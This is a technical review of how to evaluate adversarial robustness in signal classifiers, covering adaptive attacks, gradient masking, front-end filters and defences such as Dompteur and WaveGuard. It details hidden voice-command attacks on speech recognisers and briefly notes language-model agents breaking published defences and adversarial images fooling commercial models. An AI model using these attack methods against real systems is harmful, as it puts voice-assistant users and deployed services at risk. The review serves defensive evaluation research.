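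A tester also has to decide what counts as success. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for judging a randomised classifier by its average output over many draws. Attackers typically use 10 to 30 draws, but the paper's own defence needed about 150 for a stable average. With fewer, an attacker may count a chance error as a success. But an attacker with unlimited tries doesn't need to change the average. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time because of its randomness, so an attacker could submit the same image until it was misclassified.

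### From nine defences to thirteen more

Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on gradient masking. They partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences without gradient masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the reported level.

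Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence using full knowledge of how it works, and by 2020 nearly all of them did so. Tramèr and colleagues then used existing techniques to attack thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The defences' creators had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

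One defence took the logarithm of an exponential at the end of the network. This changes nothing mathematically, but it made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence. Another defence detects adversarial images by checking how the classifier's scores change when it adds noise. The original evaluation used EOT to make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer, but the detector picks up unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead used EOT to make an altered image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them.

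Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an attacker must tailor the attack to each defence, and that this "cannot be automated". The first claim has held up better than the second. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that searches through combinations of attack methods, losses and changes to the network. It can delete a layer or try three BPDA substitutes for it: the identity and two small networks trained to imitate the layer. The tool searches for perturbations on the modified network, then checks them on the original.

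Yao and colleagues compared their automated attack search with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks widely used as a standard test. On 10 of 24 defences, the search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. They say that they automated only part of the work, since the tool recombines known ideas. It is also limited on signal pipelines because it can delete a layer only if the layer's input and output have the same dimensions, so it can't delete most spectrograms and many spatial filters.

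Language models have since taken on more of the work of attacking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on breaking published defences. Together, the agents broke 87% of those that teachers had rewritten as exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' own code. Models available at the end of 2026 are much more capable than those tested, such as Claude Opus 4, so they would probably break more than 37%.

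*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) states that adaptive attacks rapidly break proposed defences, or that the defences cover only a narrow set of attacks. In the paper's experiments, images made with plain PGD on public image models fooled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That evidence concerns images and systems whose defences, if any, are unknown, so it can't show whether defences work for EEG or radio. It still makes robustness a surprising result, and a tester who seems to have found it should first suspect a flaw in the attack.

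### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of the attack itself. The test changes the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it.

For each test input, the evaluator draws random points well inside the perturbation budget and a few on its boundary, then trains a new last layer for the network to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every boundary point is an adversarial example for the new classifier. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this classifier, with its original settings, to see whether it finds an adversarial example. The evaluator also tries about as many random perturbations as the attack has steps, because the test means little if random guessing passes it.

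The creators' own attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

The method should carry over to a pipeline with a front end, provided that the tester draws the points in the raw signal and leaves the front end in place. Sometimes the tester can't plant an adversarial example, which is itself evidence that the robustness is real. With the quantiser above and the recording (0.40, 0.20), for example, every point within the budget gives the same features, so no last layer could separate them. Passing the test shows only that the attack can find one kind of adversarial example, which may be easier to find than others.

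### A protocol for a pipeline with a front end

Much of the following adapts *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) to front ends. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, so a tester still has to ask why a particular attack might be failing.

1. Bound the perturbation in the raw signal, and state the norm and the size. A budget in feature space allows features that no recording could produce. Assume that the attacker knows the front end. Random cutoffs can stay secret if the front end draws new ones for each recording, but a fixed secret filter is a poor defence, because an attacker who can query the system may be able to work it out.

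2. Differentiate every stage, exactly where possible, and use BPDA only for stages without a useful derivative. If the gradient leaves out a filter, the attack wastes effort on frequencies that the filter removes. If it replaces a stage that was already differentiable, it may discard the information the attacker needs, as happened with SABRE.

3. Compare the gradients with finite differences, using two step sizes. A very small step catches programming errors. A step about as large as the budget, or as the quantiser's own step, also catches flat regions. In the example above, rounding 0.42 and 0.32 gives 0.4 and 0.3, a slope of 1, where the derivative is zero. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six automatic checks that look for trouble during the attack itself, with a remedy for each.

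4. Raise the budget until accuracy collapses. Once a max-norm budget reaches the recording's peak, the attacker can turn every recording into silence, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. If the measured accuracy stays higher, the attack is broken. SABRE's creators reported about 93% at a budget that allowed the attacker to turn any image grey. On a set of spoken commands, they reported 95.7% under a 20-step attack and 83.6% without one, which should also have been a warning.

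5. Use several losses and several random starting points, and keep going until doubling the number of steps makes no difference. A loss can be flat where another is steep, and a start at the original recording can sit on a clamp or in digital silence, where there is no gradient. For k-winners-take-all, the original tests used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. According to Tramèr and colleagues, restarts alone often lower accuracy by 10% or more. A slow attack still counts. If one pipeline takes ten times as long to break as another, it is no more robust.

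6. Add an attack that uses no gradients, and another that sees only the final label. They have less information, so they should do worse. If they succeed where PGD fails, the gradients are masked. Perturbations made for a similar model without the defence serve the same purpose: against thermometer encoding they lowered accuracy to 67%, when the creators' white-box attack had managed only 80%. A failed gradient-free attack is weaker evidence, especially for long recordings. Ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz has 160,000 samples, and measuring the slope at each one separately takes 320,000 runs of the pipeline for a single step. These attacks also do badly against random front ends.

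7. Save each candidate in the format that the real system accepts, and run it through the deployed code. The attack may have used a substitute stage, higher precision or its own version of a filter, and a candidate that works there may fail in the real pipeline. The CERN researchers' checks changed some of their results greatly. If the front end is random, run each candidate many times.

8. Report the worst case for each recording, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works. With a set of attacks 𝒜, and c(a(x)) equal to 1 if the pipeline still classifies x correctly after attack a and 0 otherwise, the robust accuracy is:

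$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\,\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,c(a(x))$$

Suppose that two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 recordings, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the model resists both attacks on only 20 recordings.

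## Does a fixed front end by itself make a classifier more robust?

In the most direct tests, fixed front ends alone gave classifiers almost no protection. There are theoretical reasons to expect some protection, though, and a few front ends modelled on human hearing seem to force an attacker to use a louder perturbation.

### The case for a front end

A front end discards information. A bank of spatial filters removes most patterns of voltage across the electrodes, and a band-pass filter removes most frequencies. Any part of a perturbation in the removed patterns or frequencies never reaches the classifier.

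A front end can also limit how much the rest of the perturbation grows. A stage F has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

$$\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

With L2 norms, the Lipschitz constant of a filter is its largest gain at any frequency. For a fixed matrix, such as a bank of spatial filters, it is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. A logarithm has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the front end includes a floor.

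*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known constant, explains how such a bound becomes a guarantee. Suppose that the whole pipeline, from the raw signal to the class scores s, has constant L. A perturbation δ then changes the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖, which can narrow the gap between any two scores by at most √2 times that. The classifier's answer y therefore cannot change while

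$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{s_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}s_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The numerator is the margin, the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. Constants multiply along a chain, so L is at most the front end's constant times the network's. If the margin is 4, the front end's constant is 1 and the network's is 20, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.14 can change the answer. If the front end's constant is 10 instead, the guarantee covers only perturbations below 0.014. A smaller front-end constant therefore gives a larger guarantee when the margin and the network's constant stay the same, but that alone doesn't show that the classifier is more robust.

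### Halving the features

If an engineer halves every feature, the front end's Lipschitz constant also halves. But if the engineer then doubles the weights in the network's first layer, all the scores stay the same, and the same attacks succeed.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to whole networks. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions and is no harder to attack, because the margin shrinks by the same factor as the constant. Many training procedures already divide the scores by a "temperature", which, as *LiST* (2026) points out, is the same as rescaling the constant.

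A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't force the boundary between classes to be simple. Béthune and colleagues gave random labels to small photographs from a 100-class dataset and trained such a network until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels.

Robustness depends on how far the surviving perturbation can move the features relative to their distance from the decision boundary. Suppose two classes have features at +1 and −1, the boundary is at 0, and an attacker can shift a feature by up to 0.4. A front end that halves the feature moves the classes to +0.5 and −0.5 and reduces the attacker's maximum shift to 0.2, which is still 40% of the distance to the boundary. Halving only the attacker's shift, with the classes still at +1 and −1, would make the classifier more robust. A front end that left the shift at 0.4 but moved the classes to +0.1 and −0.1 would make it less robust, even if its Lipschitz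 constant were 1.

A fixed front end cannot raise the best robustness possible for a task. A large enough network that takes the raw signal as input could in principle compute the same function as the front end and its network combined, and would be exactly as robust. The front end can only change how likely training is to find a robust classifier, and only experiments can show whether it helps or hurts.

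### What a band-pass filter removes

Suppose a recording has 1,000 samples, and a filter keeps only 100 of its 1,000 dimensions. White noise spreads its power evenly across them, so the filter removes 90% of the noise power, a reduction of 10 dB. Someone who tested the system with white noise might conclude that the filter provides 10 dB of protection.

A fixed frequency filter adds no robustness against an attacker who knows the filter and has an L2 budget, because following the gradient keeps the perturbation inside the passband, as it does with spatial filters. Under a max-norm budget, the attacker may lose a little of the perturbation's power. For example, a square wave that switches between +ε and −ε has 81% of its power at its lowest frequency, so a filter that passes only that frequency reduces its power by 0.9 dB. Some perturbations fit the passband even when they are computed without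 backpropagating through the filter, as Zhang and Wu's did for EEGNet.

Worst-case perturbations also change a neural network's features far more than typical ones do. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) measured the ratio of the energy of a change in the features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, to the energy of the input change that caused it. The largest ratio they found numerically was about 1, but the ratio measured on ordinary photographs was about 0.001. Their theoretical bound was about a thousand times higher than the largest ratio they found, so a guarantee based on it would cover only minute perturbations.

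A filter can still help a classifier that has learned to use frequencies it doesn't need. For example, a linear classifier might give all 1,000 frequencies a weight of size 1, although the classes differ in only 100 of them. Under an L2 budget of ε, an attacker can shift its score by up to ε times the norm of the weights, which is 31.6ε. If a filter removes the other 900 frequencies, the maximum shift falls to 10ε and the difference between the classes stays the same. The attacker then needs a perturbation 3.2 times as large to shift the score by the same amount.

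Training could have achieved the same thing by setting those 900 weights to zero, but it may not if the recordings are few or noisy. I think this is the best argument that a band-pass filter can add robustness, but it depends on the designer knowing which frequencies distinguish the classes. If the filter removes any of those frequencies, the margin shrinks too.

### The wavelet scattering transform

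*Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) describes the wavelet scattering transform, a fixed front end with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The transform passes the signal through a bank of wavelets, which are short oscillating filters that each respond to one frequency band, and takes the magnitude of each output. It smooths these magnitudes to produce features and also passes the unsmoothed magnitudes through the wavelets again, usually for no more than three layers.

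The constant is 1 because the wavelet bank as a whole amplifies no frequency, and taking magnitudes never increases the distance between two numbers. According to *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011), the transform also preserves the signal's norm, so the constant isn't small merely because the transform shrinks the features. But the transform does not preserve distances. For example, a sound with no very low frequencies has the same features as its inverted copy, in which every sample has the opposite sign.

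The transform's inventor wanted features that change little when a signal is slightly warped. If a recording plays 1% faster, a tone at 100 Hz moves by 1 Hz, but a tone at 5,000 Hz moves by 50 Hz and may move into a different bin of a Fourier spectrum. Wavelets use wider bands at higher frequencies, so most of the tone's energy stays in the same band. This property offers no particular protection against adversarial perturbations, which need not resemble warps.

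*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with scattering and tested the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 76.4% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.04% under 20 steps of PGD with a max-norm limit of 8/255, a standard budget for these images.

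The guarantee does not make the classifier more robust because it covers only the front end. The learned layers behind it can still amplify a perturbation, by an amount that depends on training. Much of the classifier's accuracy also comes from those layers. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), a linear classifier on scattering features got 17.4% of photographs right in a test with 1,000 classes, while a ten-layer network on similar features got 68.7%.

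### Sounds that a front end cannot tell apart

Discarding information also gives an attacker freedom. If two sounds produce the same features, no classifier behind the front end can tell them apart, even if a person hears one as speech and the other as noise.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, used this to disguise spoken commands. They made a large change to the audio that kept the classifier's answer the same, rather than a small change that altered it, so that a voice assistant would obey a command its owner could not understand.

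They distorted the recordings in four ways:

- reversing short stretches of the waveform in time
- replacing the phase at each frequency with a random one
- adding loud tones above the range that recognisers keep
- speeding the speech up

Reversing a whole frame leaves its magnitude spectrum unchanged. For example, (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1) both have the magnitudes 3, √5, 1 and √5. Abdullah and colleagues often reversed stretches of only 1 to 3 milliseconds, much shorter than a typical 20-millisecond frame, so the features were similar but not identical. Shorter stretches made the speech sound more distorted, and below 1 millisecond no system transcribed it correctly.

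The attack needs no gradients and no knowledge of the model. Abdullah and colleagues tried it on ten speech recognisers and two services that identify speakers. Seven of the twelve were commercial, including recognisers from Google and IBM. For every system, they found a distorted version of each test phrase that the system still accepted. They needed fewer than ten queries to do this on the commercial services.

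They also played clips to seven of the recognisers from a loudspeaker one foot from the microphone. Mozilla's recogniser transcribed all 15 of its clips correctly, and the other six together transcribed 20 of 24. One of those six, a version of Kaldi, failed on all its original clips and succeeded only on less distorted ones.

The evidence that people can't understand the commands is much weaker. Abdullah and colleagues relied on published research about hearing rather than running a listening test, arguing that a small study would produce only anecdotes. They chose the final clips by ear, but they already knew which commands the clips contained.

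They argue that making the classifier more robust would not stop the attack, which follows if the features really are nearly the same. They also doubt that changing the front end would help, because the attack worked on Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which they describe as having no predefined signal processing. But they also say that DeepSpeech reads spectrograms, and Carlini and Wagner attacked a version of it through its MFCCs, so a front end that kept more of the phase might still resist some of these distortions.

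### Features modelled on the ear

If a front end discarded only what people can't hear, an attacker would have less room for both kinds of attack. In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj (2024) compared several front ends designed with human hearing in mind. They trained the same speech recogniser, a 13-million-parameter Conformer network, on 960 hours of audiobooks with each set of features.

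Gammatone features replace the mel bands with filters shaped like the ear's response, and the logarithm with a cube root. Shah and Raj's own design, the difference of gammatones, subtracts a wider filter from a narrower one at each frequency, so energy at neighbouring frequencies suppresses a filter's output, as in the auditory system.

Under untargeted PGD, word error rate rose least with the difference of gammatones and most with log-mel at every SPR tested. A second, targeted attack hid its perturbation where louder speech should mask it. The next table gives the targeted attack's results for the Conformer. A low error rate in the last column means the attack succeeded.

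| Features | Word error rate, clean speech | SPR of the attack | Error rate against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
| Log spectrogram, no mel bands | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| Gammatone | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.24% |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0.00% |
| Spectrogram with masked frequencies removed | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |

With the difference of gammatones, the attack still produced every word of the attacker's phrases, but the perturbation had to be 12.7 dB louder than with log-mel, or more than four times the amplitude. On a larger recogniser the gap was 11.5 dB. Shah and Raj argue that a perturbation at 8.6 dB would be very noticeable, which is likely, though they did not test this with listeners.

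Shah and Raj tested the targeted attack on only ten recordings because it takes so much computation. It is also unclear whether the features were more robust or just harder to attack with gradients. Shah and Raj suspect gradient masking for the features that remove masked frequencies, since these switch abruptly to zero. Gradient masking may also affect the difference of gammatones, because its filters subtract and their outputs can pass through zero, where a cube root is infinitely steep.

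The log spectrogram result is another reason for caution. This front end uses the same logarithm as log-mel and keeps more of the sound, yet the attack needed a perturbation 6.3 dB louder than for log-mel. Summing into mel bands gives better-behaved gradients, so log-mel may seem weaker partly because attacks on it are easier to optimise. An attack with more steps, several starting points and a smooth substitute for the cube root would help settle this.

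The ranking was different for ordinary noise. On a benchmark of more than 100 kinds of noise and distortion, plain gammatone features did best with the Conformer. Another set of features, designed to withstand noise, did no better than average on this benchmark and did poorly against the attacks.

### Cortical filters in a wake-word detector

Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, modelled a later stage of hearing. They rebuilt a published Amazon network that detects the word "Alexa" from a log-mel spectrogram. In a second version, they placed 48 fixed filters between the spectrogram and the network. Each filter responds to a particular pattern of change over time and frequency, as neurons in the auditory cortex do.

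The attacks used FGSM, PGD and two other gradient methods to create universal perturbations against three trained copies of each version, passing the gradients through the filters to the waveform. At the same max-norm budget, the perturbations were always less effective against the cortical version. That version was slightly worse at detecting wake words when set to be very strict. At one false alarm in ten hours it missed 10% of them, against 7% for the original, but at one false alarm an hour both missed 5%.

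Perturbations made for the original network were fairly steady noise, which the cortical filters respond little to, while those made for the cortical network pulsed over time. An attacker who optimizes through a filter will find perturbations that it passes, though having to do so seems to have made the attack somewhat less effective here.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed filters, because the cortical version also had extra learned layers and heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Either could have affected robustness. Kavalerov and colleagues tested only perturbations that had to work on many recordings, so the results don't show how the filters would perform against one computed for a single recording. All the perturbations were audible, even at an SPR of 25 dB.

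### Cochleagrams with and without noise

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021), a classifier with a fixed model of the inner ear as its front end was much more robust once the front end included random noise. The front end passes two seconds of sound through 211 band-pass filters, extracts the loudness of each output over time, and raises it to the power 0.3. The result is a cochleagram, which a large convolutional network uses to recognise one of 793 words.

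Dapello and colleagues trained versions with different amounts of Gaussian noise added to the cochleagram. They attacked the waveform with 32 steps of PGD and averaged the gradient over eight draws of the noise at each step. The main budget was 0.001, which gives an SPR of at least 40 dB for recordings with a root-mean-square level of 0.1.

Accuracy under attack rose with the amount of noise up to a point and then fell. The best noise level was nearly as high as the average value in the cochleagram. At that level, the network took 18 hours to train and was only slightly less robust than one trained on adversarial examples, which took 114 hours. The network with the cochleagram and no noise was the least robust.

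Dapello and colleagues checked whether the noise was only masking the gradients. Averaging over more than eight noise draws did not strengthen the attack. They also switched the noise off after training, which made the network's gradients exact. The network was then less robust than with the noise on, but still clearly more robust than one trained without noise. Much of the benefit therefore came from what the network learned during training.

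They attribute the rest to overlap between noisy and perturbed features. Noise spreads the features of one recording over a region, and a small enough perturbation moves them to a point already inside that region. A classifier that correctly classifies the noisy features will then correctly classify the perturbed ones too. More noise covers larger perturbations but also makes the regions of different words overlap, which lowers accuracy on unaltered speech.

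Noise also makes the front end's Lipschitz constant meaningful. If the noise has a fixed size, halving the features halves the classes' separation relative to the noise. The network can no longer undo this by doubling its weights, because that doubles the noise too. A small constant then limits how far an attacker can move the features relative to the noise.

### Gabor filters, scattering and noise

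Dapello and several of the same colleagues had earlier built an image classifier whose first stage imitates the visual cortex of monkeys. This stage applies fixed Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a certain width and direction, and then adds noise modelled on the variability of neurons. Su and Kempe tested the filters and the noise separately and together, and compared them with scattering, using the same small network and PGD attack as before. The next table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

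| First stage | Noise | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters | None | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Fixed random filters | Neuron-like | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Gabor filters | Neuron-like | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Scattering | None | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Learned filters, adversarial training | None | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

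Neither set of fixed filters gave any real protection without noise, and adding noise after random filters gave almost none against PGD. Gabor filters with neuron-like noise did better, but reached only about 10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. Su and Kempe attribute the original work's better results to its attack budget, which was a sixteenth of theirs.

Scattering with Gaussian noise was the most robust combination without adversarial training, but it greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training had about the same accuracy on those images, but its accuracy under PGD was 31.5%, compared with 20.7% for scattering with noise.

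The attacks averaged over the noise. PGD used the mean of ten gradients at each step, and Su and Kempe ran the version of AutoAttack meant for random classifiers. Even so, the AutoAttack results look wrong. AutoAttack is supposed to be stronger than PGD, and it was on the networks without noise, but on the noisy ones it left far more images correctly classified. It may have stopped attacking an image as soon as one draw of the noise led to a misclassification, and the classifier may then have classified that image correctly on the next draw.

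Because an attacker can choose the better attack, the robust accuracy of scattering with noise of 0.2 is at most 24.8%, not 39.9%. It could be much lower, because Su and Kempe report PGD results for only ten draws and 20 steps, while Dapello and colleagues used 64 draws and 64 steps against a noisy image network on the same photographs.

Some evidence suggests that Gabor filters help without noise. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) put them in the first layers of several image networks and reported gains of up to 9% in accuracy under attack. In one example on handwritten digits, that accuracy rose from 4.39% to 7.94%, so the network still misclassified more than nine in ten images.

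Some more recent work on these front ends addresses ordinary image damage. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added a fixed model of the retina before the Gabor stage. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose by 18.1% relative to a standard network, compared with 10.3% for the Gabor stage alone. They did not measure accuracy under adversarial attack, and Shah and Raj's results for speech suggest that front ends can rank differently on the two kinds of test.

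## Do filters and transformations added as a defence survive an attacker who knows them?

Filters and transformations added as a defence usually stop an attacker who doesn't know about them, but usually fail against one who includes them in the gradient calculation. A few seem to force this second attacker to use a louder perturbation, but the increase is hard to measure because a badly tuned attack also produces loud perturbations.

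### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

An attacker who hides a perturbation below the threshold of hearing relies on the recogniser to use sounds that people can't hear. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, tried to remove those sounds. They added two filters to Kaldi, the recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues had attacked in 2018. The first uses the hearing model from MP3 compression to estimate a threshold H for each time and frequency. It then sets to zero every STFT value whose level does not exceed that threshold by a margin Φ:

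$$T(n,k) = \begin{cases} S(n,k) & \text{if } S(n,k) \text{ is louder than } H(n,k)+\Phi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With Φ at 0 dB, the filter removes sound that the model classifies as inaudible. With a larger Φ, it also removes some audible sound. The second filter removes everything outside the 200 to 7,000 Hz band.

Eisenhofer and colleagues trained their recogniser, Dompteur, from scratch on filtered speech. The hearing filter raised ordinary Kaldi's word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%, so Kaldi had been using sounds that people can't hear. Dompteur's error rate rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% when they switched the filter off.

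The 2018 attack, which hides its perturbation below the hearing thresholds but does not account for Dompteur's filters, never succeeded against Dompteur. For the adaptive attack, Eisenhofer and colleagues passed the gradient back through both filters, setting it to zero wherever a filter had removed the signal. They tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report", with up to 2,000 steps and no limit on the perturbation. They repeated the attack with four learning rates (step sizes) and kept the faintest successful perturbation for each recording.

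The next table gives the results, with SPR averaged over 16-millisecond segments. A negative SPR means the perturbation is louder than the speech.

| System and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average SPR | SPR of the faintest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, plain attack | 50 | 5.8 dB | 14.4 dB |
| Kaldi, attack using hearing thresholds | 37 | 8.7 dB | 18.5 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 50 | 3.4 dB | 10.6 dB |
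| Dompteur, Φ = 3 dB | 50 | 0.9 dB | 8.3 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB | 5.5 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB | 3.2 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB | −13.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 dB | 2 | −13.7 dB | −11.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 | – | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues want to force the attacker to make changes that people can hear. They don't claim to stop adversarial attacks. An attacker can always replace the recording with someone speaking the target sentence, so no useful recogniser can resist every perturbation. They report that the defence made perturbations 24.33 dB louder on average, but this figure compares the hidden attack on Kaldi with the two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12 dB. The results at 6 dB are better evidence, because 46 attacks succeeded, with perturbations 10.5 dB louder than those of the plain attack on Kaldi.

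With Φ at 0 dB the difference is only 2.4 dB. The filter removes inaudible sounds but not inaudible changes to audible sounds. If a vowel has a lot of energy at some time and frequency, that value passes the filter along with any small change the attacker made to it. A larger Φ leaves the attacker fewer such places. On music, which has many loud components, the attack with Φ at 0 dB succeeded on all 50 clips, with an average SPR of 26.4 dB. The plain attack on Kaldi succeeded on 45, with an average of 23.3 dB.

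The filter also reduces accuracy on normal speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12 dB, which raises the word error rate by at least 1.82 percentage points.

The failures at high Φ do not show that the recogniser is robust. With no limit on the perturbation, a successful one almost certainly exists for every recording, since it could turn the recording into speech of the target sentence. The attack probably missed it because of the filter's sharp cut-off. The gradient is zero for every value the filter removes, so the attacker can't use it to learn that making one of them louder would help. Shah and Raj suspected the same problem in their own features that remove masked frequencies. At Φ = 6 dB, raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 1 increased the successes from 10 to 43, perhaps because large steps carry more values over the threshold by accident. Replacing the cut-off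 with a smooth function in the backward pass might make the attack succeed more often.

The learning rate also affects how loud the perturbation is. On undefended Kaldi, the plain attack succeeded on all 50 recordings at both the lowest and the highest rate, but the average SPR was 5.8 dB at the lowest and −13.7 dB at the highest. At Φ = 12 dB, only the two highest rates produced any successes, and those perturbations were just 4 to 5 dB louder than the ones for undefended Kaldi at the same rates. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe no step that makes a perturbation quieter once it works, so a better attack might need much less noise than the levels in the table.

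The band-pass filter adds little to the defence. In tests of six narrower bands with the hearing filter off, on 20 recordings each, the average SPR stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB. The attack moved its energy into the remaining band, as expected when the attacker knows the filter. When the band ended at 3,000 Hz, the attack succeeded on only 11 or 12 recordings, compared with 17 to 20 for the other bands.

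In a listening test with 355 people recruited online, the version of the clip explained 82% of the variation in quality ratings for speech. The versions included the original recording and a deliberately noisy one, which would produce a large effect by themselves, so this figure is not strong evidence that the defence made attacks more audible. Perturbations louder than the speech are certainly audible, but the test provides less evidence about how noticeable the fainter ones are at low Φ.

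### WaveGuard: transcribing everything twice

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) is designed to detect adversarial recordings rather than resist them. It transcribes a recording, applies a transformation to the recording and transcribes the result. If the two transcriptions differ by more than a threshold, it treats the recording as an attack. The idea is that a mild distortion leaves the transcription of ordinary speech largely unchanged but destroys the fine detail that an adversarial perturbation depends on.

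They compared five transformations:

- reducing the volume of very low and very high frequencies with shelf filters
- rounding each sample to 6 bits
- reducing the sampling rate from 16 to 6 kHz and restoring it by interpolation
- computing a mel spectrogram and rebuilding a waveform from it
- linear predictive coding (LPC), which describes each short window of speech by 20 filter coefficients and generates new speech by passing random noise through that filter

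To defeat the detector, a perturbation must make the recogniser output the attacker's phrase both before and after the transformation. Hussain and colleagues therefore added the two losses together:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,\tau) + \ell(g(x+\delta),\tau), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here τ is the target phrase and ℓ measures how far the transcription is from it. The attack ran for 5,000 steps against DeepSpeech on 100 recordings and reduced the cap on the perturbation by a fifth after each success.

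The next table gives the share of recordings that the detector correctly classified as altered or unaltered. Guessing would give 50%. The unaware attack is Carlini and Wagner's. The caps are in 16-bit units. The last column compares the peak of the perturbation that defeated the detector with the peak of the recording.

| Transformation | Unaware attack | Adaptive, cap 500 | Adaptive, cap 1,000 | Adaptive, cap 4,000 | Peak when defeated |
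|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf filters | 99.5% | 50% | – | – | 44 dB below |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.5% | 50% | – | – | 37 dB below |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | – | – | 33 dB below |
| LPC | 100% | 86% | 72.5% | 50% | 17 dB below |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 100% | 95.5% | 84% | 50% | 15 dB below |

The five defences appear almost equally effective against an attacker who doesn't know about them, but the shelf filters give almost no protection against one who adapts to them. Attacking DeepSpeech with no detector took a perturbation 45 dB below the recording, and the shelf filters raised the level the attacker needed by only about 1 dB.

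The ranking depends heavily on how Hussain and colleagues computed the gradients. They began with BPDA, using the identity in the backward pass, and this defeated the shelf filters and the rounding. For the change of sampling rate, it worked only with loud perturbations, so they rebuilt that step with differentiable interpolation.

Attacks that used the identity failed completely against LPC and the mel spectrogram. With LPC, the detector caught every attack even when the cap was raised to 16,000, which allows a perturbation with a higher peak than the recording. A tester who ran only this attack would have reported a perfect defence. Using the identity means assuming that raising an input sample raises the same output sample. But LPC drives its filter with random noise, and rebuilding audio from a mel spectrogram requires guessing the phase, so in both cases the new waveform can sound like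 the old one without matching it sample by sample.

Hussain and colleagues then rebuilt both transformations in differentiable form, including the Griffin-Lim algorithm in the mel version. For LPC, they used the same random noise in the defence and the attack, so the attacker didn't have to average over draws. Both detectors failed, but only against perturbations more than 25 times as large as those used on the undefended recogniser.

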